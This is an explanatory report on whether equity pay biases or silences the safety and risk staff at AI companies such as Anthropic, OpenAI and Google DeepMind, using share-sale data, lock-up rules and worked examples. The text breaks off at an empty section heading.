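# Do Company Shares Bias the Safety Staff of AI Companies?

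## How safety staff come to own shares in the companies they assess

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ people to judge how dangerous those models are. These employees usually receive part of their pay as equity, meaning any pay whose value follows the company's share price. Critics argue that equity gives them a financial reason to keep quiet when they should raise an alarm, and some critics want companies to pay risk evaluators in cash. The dispute is about whether equity actually changes what evaluators conclude or what they are willing to say.

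A decision from the summer of 2026 shows where owning shares could matter. In August Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long Risk Report assessing the dangers of its own models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires such a report to explain the company's reasoning on whether the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. Part of the August report dealt with automated research, the worry that AI systems will do so much of the work of building their successors that progress outruns any precautions. Anthropic's threshold for this danger is met if its models could replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its pace (or looks set to) and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. To apply the second test, somebody has to decide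 what the normal pace was, how to measure the new one, and how much of the difference to attribute to AI rather than to extra staff or computing power.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report with access to a private version and a good deal of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

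An Anthropic employee who came to that second view while drafting the report would have had to write up an unwelcome finding. If a model may have crossed a warning line, that is a reason to take heavier precautions and possibly to hold the model back. The company was three months away from selling its shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says the value of an AI business depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers admit could do worldwide harm. At the end of September, people with Anthropic stock options had combined paper gains of US$119 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The company has not disclosed how those gains are divided among its workers, so outsiders can't tell what the people who wrote the Risk Report own. They probably hold some equity, since Anthropic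 has offered it even to administrative staff.

### From the first grant to the stock exchange

Staff can receive equity in several forms. A share is part ownership of the company. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which the company sets when it grants the option. The option gains value only as far as the share price rises above the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share on a later date, usually on condition that the employee still works there. The employee pays nothing for it, so it keeps some value even when the share price falls. Before it restructured in 2025, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units, which were claims on the company's future profits, instead of ordinary shares.

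Suppose a biologist named Lena joins a young AI company to test whether its models could help somebody make a weapon. Besides her salary, she gets 48,000 options with an exercise price of $1. They vest, or become hers, over four years at 1,000 a month, but none vest until she has been there six months, a wait known as a cliff. She then gets 6,000 options at once, but would leave with none if she resigned in her fifth month. Anthropic also has a six-month cliff, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and warned publicly in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, had reportedly been there only four months, so none of his equity had vested.

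In Lena's second year, new investors buy shares in the company at $11 each. This sets a new valuation, the price that the latest buyers put on the whole company. By the end of the year, her 24,000 vested options show a gain of $240,000, but she can't spend it. The company is private, meaning its shares don't trade on any exchange, and she has nobody to sell to. At the end of the third year, the company arranges a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares at a set price. The price is $21, and the limit is a quarter of what has vested. Lena uses 9,000 of her options, paying $9,000 for shares that she immediately sells for $189,000. She keeps the other 39,000 options, of which 12,000 have yet to vest. To keep her, the company then grants her 4,000 restricted stock units, which vest evenly over four more years.

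At the end of Lena's fifth year the company lists on a stock exchange through an initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, and the market then sets the share price every day. At $41 a share, her options and the 2,000 units that have vested come to about $1.64 million before tax. She still can't sell, because she has signed a lock-up, an agreement that bars insiders from selling for a fixed period after the listing so that they don't dump their stock straight away. The period is usually 90 or 180 days, according to Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*, though a company may let staff sell in stages, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes for Anthropic. If Lena's shares drop to $31 during the lock-up, she loses $410,000 on paper and can't sell to limit the loss. Falls on that scale happen.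 Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 in November 2026 and ended the same week at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

Suppose Lena receives a draft risk report during the lock-up. Every dollar off the share price costs her $41,000, and if she resigns over the release, she also forfeits her 2,000 unvested units. Even after the lock-up ends, she may not be free to sell, because a tester who knows of a danger the market has not heard about has inside information, and the law restricts trading on it. Anthropic goes further and requires most of its staff, after two early chances to sell, to schedule their sales in advance through written trading plans, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Such rules protect other investors, but they also keep the people who first learn of a problem invested while they decide what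 to say about it.

### Why young companies pay this way

Paying staff partly in equity saves cash. A company that spends heavily on computing power before it earns much can offer a modest salary plus shares, and existing shareholders bear the cost because each new share reduces the fraction of the company they own. Equity also attracts people, since an early employee may end up with far more than any salary would have brought. It gives them a reason to stay as well, because those who leave early lose their unvested equity, and new grants like Lena's restricted stock units mean that they nearly always have some.

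Safety staff get equity because practically all employees do, not because of their safety work. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, and The Business Times describes equity as one of its main recruiting tools. In May 2024 the company advertised for an assistant to manage leaders' calendars and process expense claims, and told applicants that equity would be "a major component of the total compensation".

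As a result, the size of a person's stake is a poor guide to their rank. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private-company shares, told the newspaper that early employees in very junior roles should gain more from the Anthropic listing than people who joined in very senior roles just before it. A junior tester who joined in the early years may therefore have more money tied to the share price than the manager who approves her work.

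### Who the safety and risk staff are

Safety and risk staff are the employees who test models for danger, write risk reports or advise on whether the company may train or release a model. They influence decisions at several points, most of which leave room for discretion.

Test results depend a lot on how hard the testers try. Anthropic (2026) admitted in the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating those abilities was low. Still, testers who stop early will tend to make a model look weaker, and so safer, without falsifying anything.

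Writing the report means choosing words for how likely or serious a risk is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses its headings to describe unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model's having harmful aims that nobody has noticed) as "very unlikely", particular training processes as "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it, and the expected harm from known misalignment as "low". It also acknowledges, in a heading in its limitations section, that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes. Reasonable people could choose slightly stronger or weaker wording for any of these judgements.

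Advice on release is less visible. Anthropic has told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will spot every capability it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. For some years the company has had a Responsible Scaling Officer to help carry out its Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that co-founder Jared Kaplan would take over the post from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. Founders also hold shares, so the question of equity extends beyond the people who run the tests.

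Safety staff influence decisions largely through persuasion. GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic has since dropped the unconditional promise, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful firms could set the pace, though it says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Without an automatic pause, someone has to argue for acting on an adverse finding. GovAI counts eleven other companies with similar frameworks, so employees there probably make similar judgements.

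Staff can also speak out, inside or outside the company. In the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to a process for staff to notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously of possible breaches. In 2026 it widened the reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a podcast essay from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin argues that internal objections and public resignations are among the main ways to hold AI companies to account, partly because managers fear losing the talent they need.

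In this report, an overseer is anyone, inside or outside a company, whose job is to judge its risks or restrain it. Overseers include METR and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's directors, as well as employees. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested", and the company's scaling policy calls for a "disinterested" outside reviewer for Risk Reports in the case of automated research. Anthropic thus already treats having no stake as a qualification for some of the people who check its work, while shares are part of the pay of the staff whose work they check.

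### Conflict of interest, bias and silence

A conflict of interest is an arrangement that gives a person a private reason to judge one way, whether or not it changes their judgement. Bias is a shift in judgement, conscious or not, caused by a private interest. You can establish a conflict by reading an employment contract, but bias is much harder to establish because you need some idea of what the same person would have concluded without the shares.

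Coxon's conflict of interest did not stop him from saying things that could hurt the share price. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and told an audience at Stanford University that he liked the money, while accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Nobody knows whether he would have spoken sooner or more harshly without the shares, and he worked on training models rather than on assessing their risks. Similarly, METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold should not be taken as evidence of bias. The threshold rests on words like "plausible", and METR's own team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

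Equity could shift safety staff's judgement or discourage them from voicing it fully. Suppose Lena's test results are ambiguous. Because she holds 41,000 shares, she might read them more kindly than she otherwise would, ask for one more experiment before believing the bad result, and sincerely report that the model is safe enough. Or she might correctly conclude that the release should wait, but put it mildly, tell only her manager, or watch the launch go ahead and say nothing.

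Shares can shift an employee's judgement or keep her silent, and these harms need different remedies. Someone without a stake can uncover a shifted judgement by working through the same evidence, which is roughly what METR did. This is less likely to uncover doubts an employee has kept to herself, since they may not appear in any document, although interviews with staff, which METR also held, might bring some of them out. Protection from retaliation can help an employee who sees a danger but is afraid to speak, but not one who has convinced herself that the danger isn't there. Unvested equity matters most for silence, because employees who resign in protest forfeit it.

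Things other than shares can also keep an overseer quiet. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to models and free usage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They state that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed their text.

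## What the shares are worth and when staff can sell them

Equity's influence on someone who assesses risk depends on how much they hold and whether they can sell it. A tester who has already sold most of her shares loses little if a bad finding lowers the price. Public records give a good idea of how much Anthropic's staff hold in total, but it is much harder to establish what any one person holds.

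### Prices and share sales from 2023 to 2026

The exercise prices of Anthropic's options show how fast its shares have risen, because private companies normally set the exercise price at the estimated value of a share on the day of the grant. Options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents, and options granted in 2024 averaged $1.30, according to The Business Times. *Voluntary, revocable*, by the Fortune journalist Canelakes (2026), reports that the company sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026.

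Until then, staff could sell only when the company arranged a sale and set its terms. In spring 2025, Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former employees with at least two years' service, at the valuation of its March funding round. Each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, but no more than $2 million worth, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The $2 million limit affected anyone with more than $10 million in shares, so someone with $40 million had to keep at least $38 million.

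Staff who sold also missed a large gain. By the time of the listing, Anthropic's valuation was about 24 times higher than at the buyback. The share price rose by less because the company had issued many new shares in between, but stock sold for $2 million in 2025 would still have been worth tens of millions. If a safety researcher sold to reduce her conflict of interest, her colleagues may well remember what she gave up when they decide whether to do the same.

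Anthropic arranged a much larger sale in February 2026. Outside investors bought the shares this time, and current and former staff needed only one year's service to sell, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. TechBriefly (2026) put the likely total at $5 billion to $6 billion, depending on how many people took part. Even $6 billion was less than 2% of the company's value. The service requirement excluded the newest employees, who were probably a large part of the fast-growing workforce.

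OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025, according to *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu* on the Croatian news site tportal. A company that runs such sales can decide who may take part, and OpenAI's power to exclude former staff became part of the 2024 dispute over its exit agreements.

Reported valuations can seem to disagree because the press uses two measures. The pre-money valuation is the company's price before the new investors' cash goes in, and the post-money valuation includes that cash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 as $900 billion before $65 billion of new money, while Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) gave $965 billion for the same round. The same two reports put OpenAI's March round at $730 billion and $852 billion. Valuations have also risen quickly. Anthropic's nearly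 doubled between September and November 2025, when Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025).

OpenAI's staff are still waiting for the company to list on a stock exchange. It applied confidentially in June 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*) and hoped to list before the end of the year. In September it wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the start of December it had lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, given investors more time to commit and postponed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. The Turkish broadcaster NTV's *Gelir hedefi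 tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had so far found only $11 billion of the $20 billion.

A valuation of $1.25 trillion would still be almost 50% higher than in March, so OpenAI's staff have done well on paper. But anyone there who now advises holding back a model does so while the company is trying to win over reluctant investors and its revenue is about 20% below its internal goal. In December its president, Greg Brockman, told employees in a memo to prepare for the scrutiny public companies face and described revenue as the most important business measure, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. He also promised that safety and security would be part of everything the company does.

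The table below lists the main prices and share sales. Valuations are post-money where the reports give both measures.

| Date | Company | Valuation or price | Share sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Anthropic | Options outstanding at an average exercise price of $0.52 | – | The Business Times |
| 2024 | Anthropic | New options at an average exercise price of $1.30 | – | The Business Times |
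| March 2025 | Anthropic | $61.5 billion | Buyback that spring of several hundred million dollars; limit of 20% of holdings and $2 million each; two years' service | The Decoder |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $183 billion | – | Business Standard |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | About $500 billion | $6.6 billion | tportal |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | About $350 billion | – | Business Standard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380 billion | $5–6 billion planned, at about $350 billion; one year's service | TechBriefly, Outlook Business |
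| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852 billion | – | Michigan Public |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $965 billion | – | Michigan Public |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion, at $83 a share | Staff may sell 10% on the first day and up to 35% more after annual results | Canelakes, The Business Times |
| December 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion sought | Listing planned for the first half of 2027 | Exame |

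### Anthropic's listing and the rules on selling

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company before it sells shares to the public. Option holders had $119 billion in paper gains on 30 September, of which about $73 billion came from options that had already vested. The remaining $46 billion was unvested, so anyone who resigned that day would have forfeited their part of it. These figures cover only options, not restricted stock units or shares that staff already owned.

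The average exercise price of those options was $2.91. At $83 a share, an option at that price shows a gain of about $80, so it behaves almost exactly like a share. Even at $10 a share, the holder would be $7.09 ahead. Early employees can therefore lose a great deal of money and still have a gain. Recent hires are more exposed if the company granted them options shortly before the listing, at an exercise price close to the market price, because a moderate fall could wipe out their whole gain.

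The share price closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading, Thursday 19 November, and at $87.64 the following Monday. An employee with 100,000 shares lost $953,000 on paper between those two closes.

Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. They can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. Mint places this second window after the first quarterly results, but it probably means the same announcement, because the annual results should be the first that Anthropic publishes as a listed company. Most other restrictions end after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or on 17 May, 180 days after the prospectus of 18 November, whichever comes first. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares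 until spring. The founders have to wait up to a year, although Financial Express reports that they may transfer up to 29% of their holdings around the time the staff restrictions end.

After the two early windows, most staff must sell through written trading plans, called 10b5-1 plans after a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. Each plan fixes the number of shares, the price and the date. Anthropic's staff can set up a plan only during a five-day window around the quarterly results. The SEC requires them to wait at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic has doubled this to 60 days for many employees. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic staff, told Business Insider that companies have generally reserved such requirements for executives and senior managers.

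Suppose the company employing Lena, the biologist in the earlier example, had the same rules. She could sell 4,100 of her 41,000 shares on the first day and 14,350 after the annual results, leaving her with 22,550. In the next window, she sets up a plan to sell 5,000 of these in 60 days' time. Five weeks later, her tests suggest that a new model could help somebody make a weapon. She can't bring the sale forward to profit from what she knows. But she knows the sale date, which gives her a reason to delay the finding, because if it comes out a month late, she will have sold those 5,000 shares before the price falls.

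The plans could also make safety work easier. Greenip said they let executives talk more freely to employees about sensitive matters, because nobody can trade on the information at short notice. People who assess risk need to know about unreleased models and planned launches, and a company that worries about insider trading has a reason to tell as few people as possible.

### What individual employees hold

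The prospectus lists the awards of some senior people. Krishna Rao, the finance chief, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, which came to roughly $1 billion at the expected listing price. Only outside estimates are available for ordinary employees.

Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that 598 employees, excluding the founders, would each hold at least $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that CNBC counted at least 400 early hires above the same threshold. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could each hold at least $1 million in vested equity before tax if the company were worth $1.35 trillion. Sacra's estimate doesn't conflict with the other two, because it uses a much lower threshold and a different measure of who and what to count.

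Hill and Sacra based their estimates on public information and allowed for factors such as vesting periods, past share sales and how long employees tend to stay. Reuters, whose report The Business Times carried, could not verify either estimate. The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes an earlier Hill estimate, from the weeks before the listing, that only about 50 early employees would pass $100 million, 1,200 would pass $10 million and another 3,000 would have at least $1 million. The later count of people above $100 million is about 12 times as high. Investors already expected a valuation above $1 trillion when Hill made the lower estimate, so a higher share price can't explain most of the difference.

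If 598 people each held at least $100 million, together they would hold at least $59.8 billion, which is half of all the option gains that Anthropic reported. That's possible, particularly as staff also own shares outright, but it would mean that about a ninth of the workforce held a very large part of the total.

Fore also reports that Anthropic's employees hold a total of $232 billion, or about $44 million each. This average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. If one person at a ten-person company had $400 million and the others had $4 million each, the average would be $43.6 million, though nobody would have close to that amount. Holdings at Anthropic are similarly unequal because its workforce grew so quickly. At least four in five of those employed in September 2026 had joined after 2024, too late to get the cheapest options.

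It's also unclear whether the $232 billion includes the seven founders. Fore puts their fortunes at about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. If it does, the average for everyone else falls to about $17.5 million, and the typical employee probably has much less.

When someone joined is a better guide to what they hold. Weinberg calculated for the New York Times, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million on average once the options vested. Someone who joined a year before the listing might be a millionaire on paper.

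None of these sources separates safety and risk staff from everyone else. On Weinberg's figures, a tester who received options on $300,000 of stock in 2024 would end up with about $20 million. A tester who joined in June 2026 would not yet have reached the six-month cliff when Anthropic listed, and would have owned no shares. If both worked on the same risk report, the longer-serving tester would probably have more influence over the wording, because she knows the models and the company better, and she would also have far more money at stake.

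### The donation match

Many Anthropic employees plan to give some of their shares to charity, and the company adds shares of its own. According to informal accounts, people who joined by 2024 could pledge up to half of their equity and have Anthropic add three shares for each one they gave. For those who joined from 2025 on, the company reportedly adds one share for each one given, on up to a quarter of their equity. Earlier employees reportedly kept the more generous terms. Canelakes reports that about half of the staff take part and that the plan documents Anthropic filed with its prospectus confirm both ratios.

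Anthropic pays its part in Class N shares, which have no votes. It told investors that they otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary shares and generally become voting shares when holders sell them to an unrelated buyer, so the charity should get the full market price. Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges staff made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, a summary of a TechCrunch report. Using a share price of about $95, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. If these estimates are right, roughly two thirds of the money employees pledged came from people on the three-for-one terms.

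A pledge reduces the amount a safety employee could lose herself, but it may not reduce her conflict of interest if she also cares how much her charities receive. Suppose an early employee has 100,000 shares and pledges half of them on the three-for-one terms. Anthropic adds 150,000, so her chosen charities will receive 200,000 shares while she keeps 50,000. If the price falls by $10 before she hands over the pledged shares, she loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $1 million and the charities nothing.

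The pledge has halved her reason to protect the share price if she thinks only about her own money, but made it two and a half times as strong if she cares as much about the charities as about herself. For a newer colleague who has the same number of shares and pledges a quarter of them on the one-for-one terms, the combined loss would be $1.25 million.

Safety staff may feel this more than most. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to groups linked with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which causes do the most good. A risk evaluator could believe that a high share price will fund work that makes AI safe. Because she wouldn't see this as a selfish interest, she might find it harder to notice if it affected her judgement.

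The financial tie lasts until the charity sells the shares. Staff who can't give away most of their shares before spring 2027 will stay exposed to the share price until then, and some may not keep their pledges, which would reduce the total given. Many will probably give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that let donors hand over shares now and recommend later where the money should go. These funds can sell the shares immediately, which would end the donor's exposure even if the money took years to reach the charities that will use it.

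### Google DeepMind and shares in a larger company

Staff at Google DeepMind receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, which earns most of its revenue from advertising and also has a large cloud computing business. Anthropic sells little besides access to its Claude models. If Google DeepMind's testers advised holding back the next Gemini model for three months, the delay would probably cost them a much smaller share of their wealth than a similar delay would cost Anthropic's testers.

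Suppose bad news about one model cuts a company's market value by $50 billion. An employee with $10 million in shares would lose about $360,000 if the company had been worth $1.4 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the start of December, but only $125,000 if it had been worth $4 trillion. In practice the gap is likely to be wider, since investors have less reason to lower their valuation of a company that has other large businesses.

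Alphabet's staff can also sell more easily. Its shares have traded on a stock exchange for more than twenty years, so employees don't have to wait for a tender offer or a listing. Mint notes that large technology companies usually bar staff from trading during blackout periods and leave them fairly free to sell at other times. A Google DeepMind employee worried about a conflict of interest could sell her shares as they vested and put the money elsewhere, whereas an Anthropic employee with the same worry could have sold only a small part of her holdings before the listing.

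Still, the value of Alphabet's shares depends partly on AI. According to Exame, investors' doubts that AI spending will pay off have hurt both Google's shares and Anthropic's listing. Google has also invested in Anthropic, and Financial Express lists Google among the companies likely to gain most from the listing. Google DeepMind's staff therefore have a small indirect stake in a competitor, and a discovery that frightened investors about AI in general could lower the value of their shares too.

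## How a shareholding could change a safety judgment

A tester who holds shares loses money by giving a warning only if the company acts on it and the share price falls as a result. If the company would have delayed the model anyway, the price falls whatever she says. If it would have launched regardless, her warning doesn't move the price. What she says costs her money only when it tips the decision, which gives a simple estimate of what a warning costs her on average:

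Expected cost of a warning = number of shares × fall in the share price if the company heeds the warning × chance that the warning decides the matter

Suppose Marta joined Anthropic in 2024 and received 250,000 options. The average exercise price that year was $1.30, and Anthropic later sold its shares to the public at $83. Those two prices are real, and the rest of the example is invented. Her gain would be $81.70 an option, or $20.4 million in all. She believes Anthropic should delay a new model by three months for more tests, that the delay would lower the share price by 10%, and that she has a one in five chance of swaying the decision. The fall would cost her $8.30 an option, or about $2.1 million, so her expected loss from arguing for the delay is a fifth of that, or $415,000.

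She may still speak up. She might think that preventing a disaster is worth far more than $415,000, and even after the fall she would have more than $18 million.

Her colleague Ben joined shortly before the listing and has 250,000 options at $75. A 10% fall would take the price to $74.70, below his exercise price, and wipe out his $2 million gain. His expected cost is $400,000, slightly less than Marta's, but she would lose only about a tenth of what she has made. Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached $108.99 on 30 November, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026). Ben would have gained nothing by exercising his options at the first price and about $8.5 million at the second.

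Options like Ben's also reward risk-taking. Suppose a launch is equally likely to push the share price up to $108 or down to $58. The average is still $83, so on average Marta neither gains nor loses. Ben makes $33 an option if the launch goes well and loses at most his present $8 if it goes badly, so his average gain doubles to about $4.1 million. Even if the launch had only a one in three chance of success, his average gain would still rise, to $2.75 million, while an ordinary shareholder would lose about 10% on average.

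### Does caution lower the share price?

The assumed 10% fall is the least certain number in the example. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School expects a company's share price to react when it makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, and he thinks Anthropic employees' shares could influence their approach to risk, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

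The only real case so far points the other way. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. The shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Marta's holding would have gained $3.6 million in value.

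Investors had other reasons to buy, though. The shares joined the MSCI global indices at the close that day, which forces index funds to buy them, and traders were speculating that November revenue had beaten expectations. Other technology shares rose too. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that Alphabet rose 7.4%, and suggests that bargain hunters were buying Anthropic after it had fallen below its listing price the week before. The jump doesn't show that investors like delays, only that a company can announce one without its share price falling.

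Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the delay. If a tester finds that a model already on sale could help somebody make a weapon, the news is much worse, because the company may have to withdraw the model and customers will wonder what else its earlier checks missed.

The fall also depends on what investors already expect. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a social mission against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the listing that some investors might pay less for the stock because of this. If they did, the price already reflects some expected delays, and a new one will lower it less. A delay lowers the price more when a competitor is close behind. Stavros Gadinis of the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic was able to hold back its Mythos model for several months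 when its leaders felt they were ahead of their competitors.

Marta can't know any of this precisely, and her judgement depends on how far she expects the shares to fall, even if they don't. Afterwards, she may also find it hard to separate the effect of her warning from other price movements. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before the market opened on the day after the listing, amid fears that insiders would sell.

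### What makes the pressure stronger or weaker

A fall in the share price reduces the value of all Marta's options, vested and unvested, but she loses the unvested ones altogether if she leaves. Suppose 100,000 of her options are unvested, with a gain of $8.2 million. If she thinks there is a 5% chance that speaking up will lead to her departure, that adds about $408,000 to her expected loss, nearly as much as the whole share-price effect. She runs this risk even if the company ignores her warning.

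By the end of the early sale windows, Marta could have sold 45% of her holding, which would cut the $415,000 to about $228,000. Until then, she cares about the price on the day she can sell. A dip that reverses before that day costs her nothing, so the pressure is greatest just before a window opens. The largest early window opens on the second full trading day after Anthropic's annual results, when up to 1.7 billion shares become eligible for sale, according to Financial Express. Like Lena with her scheduled sale, Marta has a reason to let a bad finding wait until she has sold.

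Pledging half of her stake to charity on Anthropic's three-for-one terms would halve the expected cost if she cares only about her own money, but raise it to about $1 million if she values the charities' money as much as her own.

Savings make a loss easier to bear. If Ben has savings of $200,000, the fall takes him from $2.2 million to $200,000. If he had made $20 million at an earlier company, he would hardly notice the loss. Anthropic's seven founders each sold about $280 million of shares at the listing price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). They will never need more money, but each still has a stake of more than $20 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them over $2 billion. That could sway them if they still care about getting richer, or about the success that the share price seems to measure.

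The chance of deciding the matter varies most from person to person. For a junior tester with Marta's options and a 2% chance, the expected cost of speaking up is $41,500. For a head of testing with a 50% chance, it is about $1 million. A warning from someone with more influence is also more likely to prevent the harm. The junior tester therefore faces little pressure from her shares, but she also has little to gain by speaking up, and she risks annoying her manager whether or not the warning works.

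Shares also carry votes, which can affect safety without changing how anyone interprets a test. The founders and a majority of the voting shareholders could together dissolve the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's directors. Tallarita describes a dispute over delaying a model in which founders and employees join forces against the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it.

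### Motives that the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that Marta first works out how dangerous the model is and then decides what to say. Motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, would affect the first step. Researchers have studied it in laboratory experiments with money at stake. Suppose a test gives the wrong answer one time in five. If Marta accepts every result, she misses a real danger 20% of the time. If she accepts reassuring results at once but believes an alarming one only when a second test confirms it, she misses the danger 36% of the time, even though her rule looks sensible and she reports every result truthfully as she understands it.

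Other things besides shares could make her do this. She might like her colleagues, or have spent a year on the safeguards she is now testing. She might also believe that the world is safer if her company stays ahead. A commenter on the online essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* suggested that employees may think a risky launch is right because their company's failure would give power to less responsible competitors. The commenter found it worrying that people in so many AI companies believe this about their own employer, when they can't all be right. An employee who believes this has a reason to protect her company's position even if it pays her entirely in cash.

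Employees who fear for their jobs have more at stake than unvested options, including salary, promotion and their colleagues' regard. Another commenter on the essay, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the company rarely fires people for caring about extinction. In his experience, those who worry about it mostly leave because they feel sidelined, and people win promotion and resources for work that obviously helps the company. He offered these as guesses from the inside, and also guessed that many senior staff no longer work for the money. The essay describes a trap for employees who expect the company to replace them with someone more compliant if they object. Each expects to lose the job and see the model launch anyway, so objecting looks pointless to all of them, even if they would all rather stop.

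Companies could also end up with optimistic staff without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and qualified applicants' estimates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so that they are right on average. If only those who put the risk below 6% are willing to take the job, the staff's average estimate will be 3%. They will all be sincere, but none of them will argue that the risk is as high as 10%.

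Equity could strengthen this effect. An applicant who thinks the company will probably have to stop for safety reasons should put a low value on its shares, so an offer made up largely of shares will appeal more to people who expect the company to continue. Anthropic appears to screen for this. Its interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. But candidates can guess the right answer, and that answer is much easier to give before they own any shares.

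Selection has also worked in the other direction. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the community of people worried about AI safety. These people now tend to have the largest stakes, so the employees with the strongest financial reason to play down a danger may also have been the most motivated to look for one when they joined.

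### Shareholders lose from disasters too

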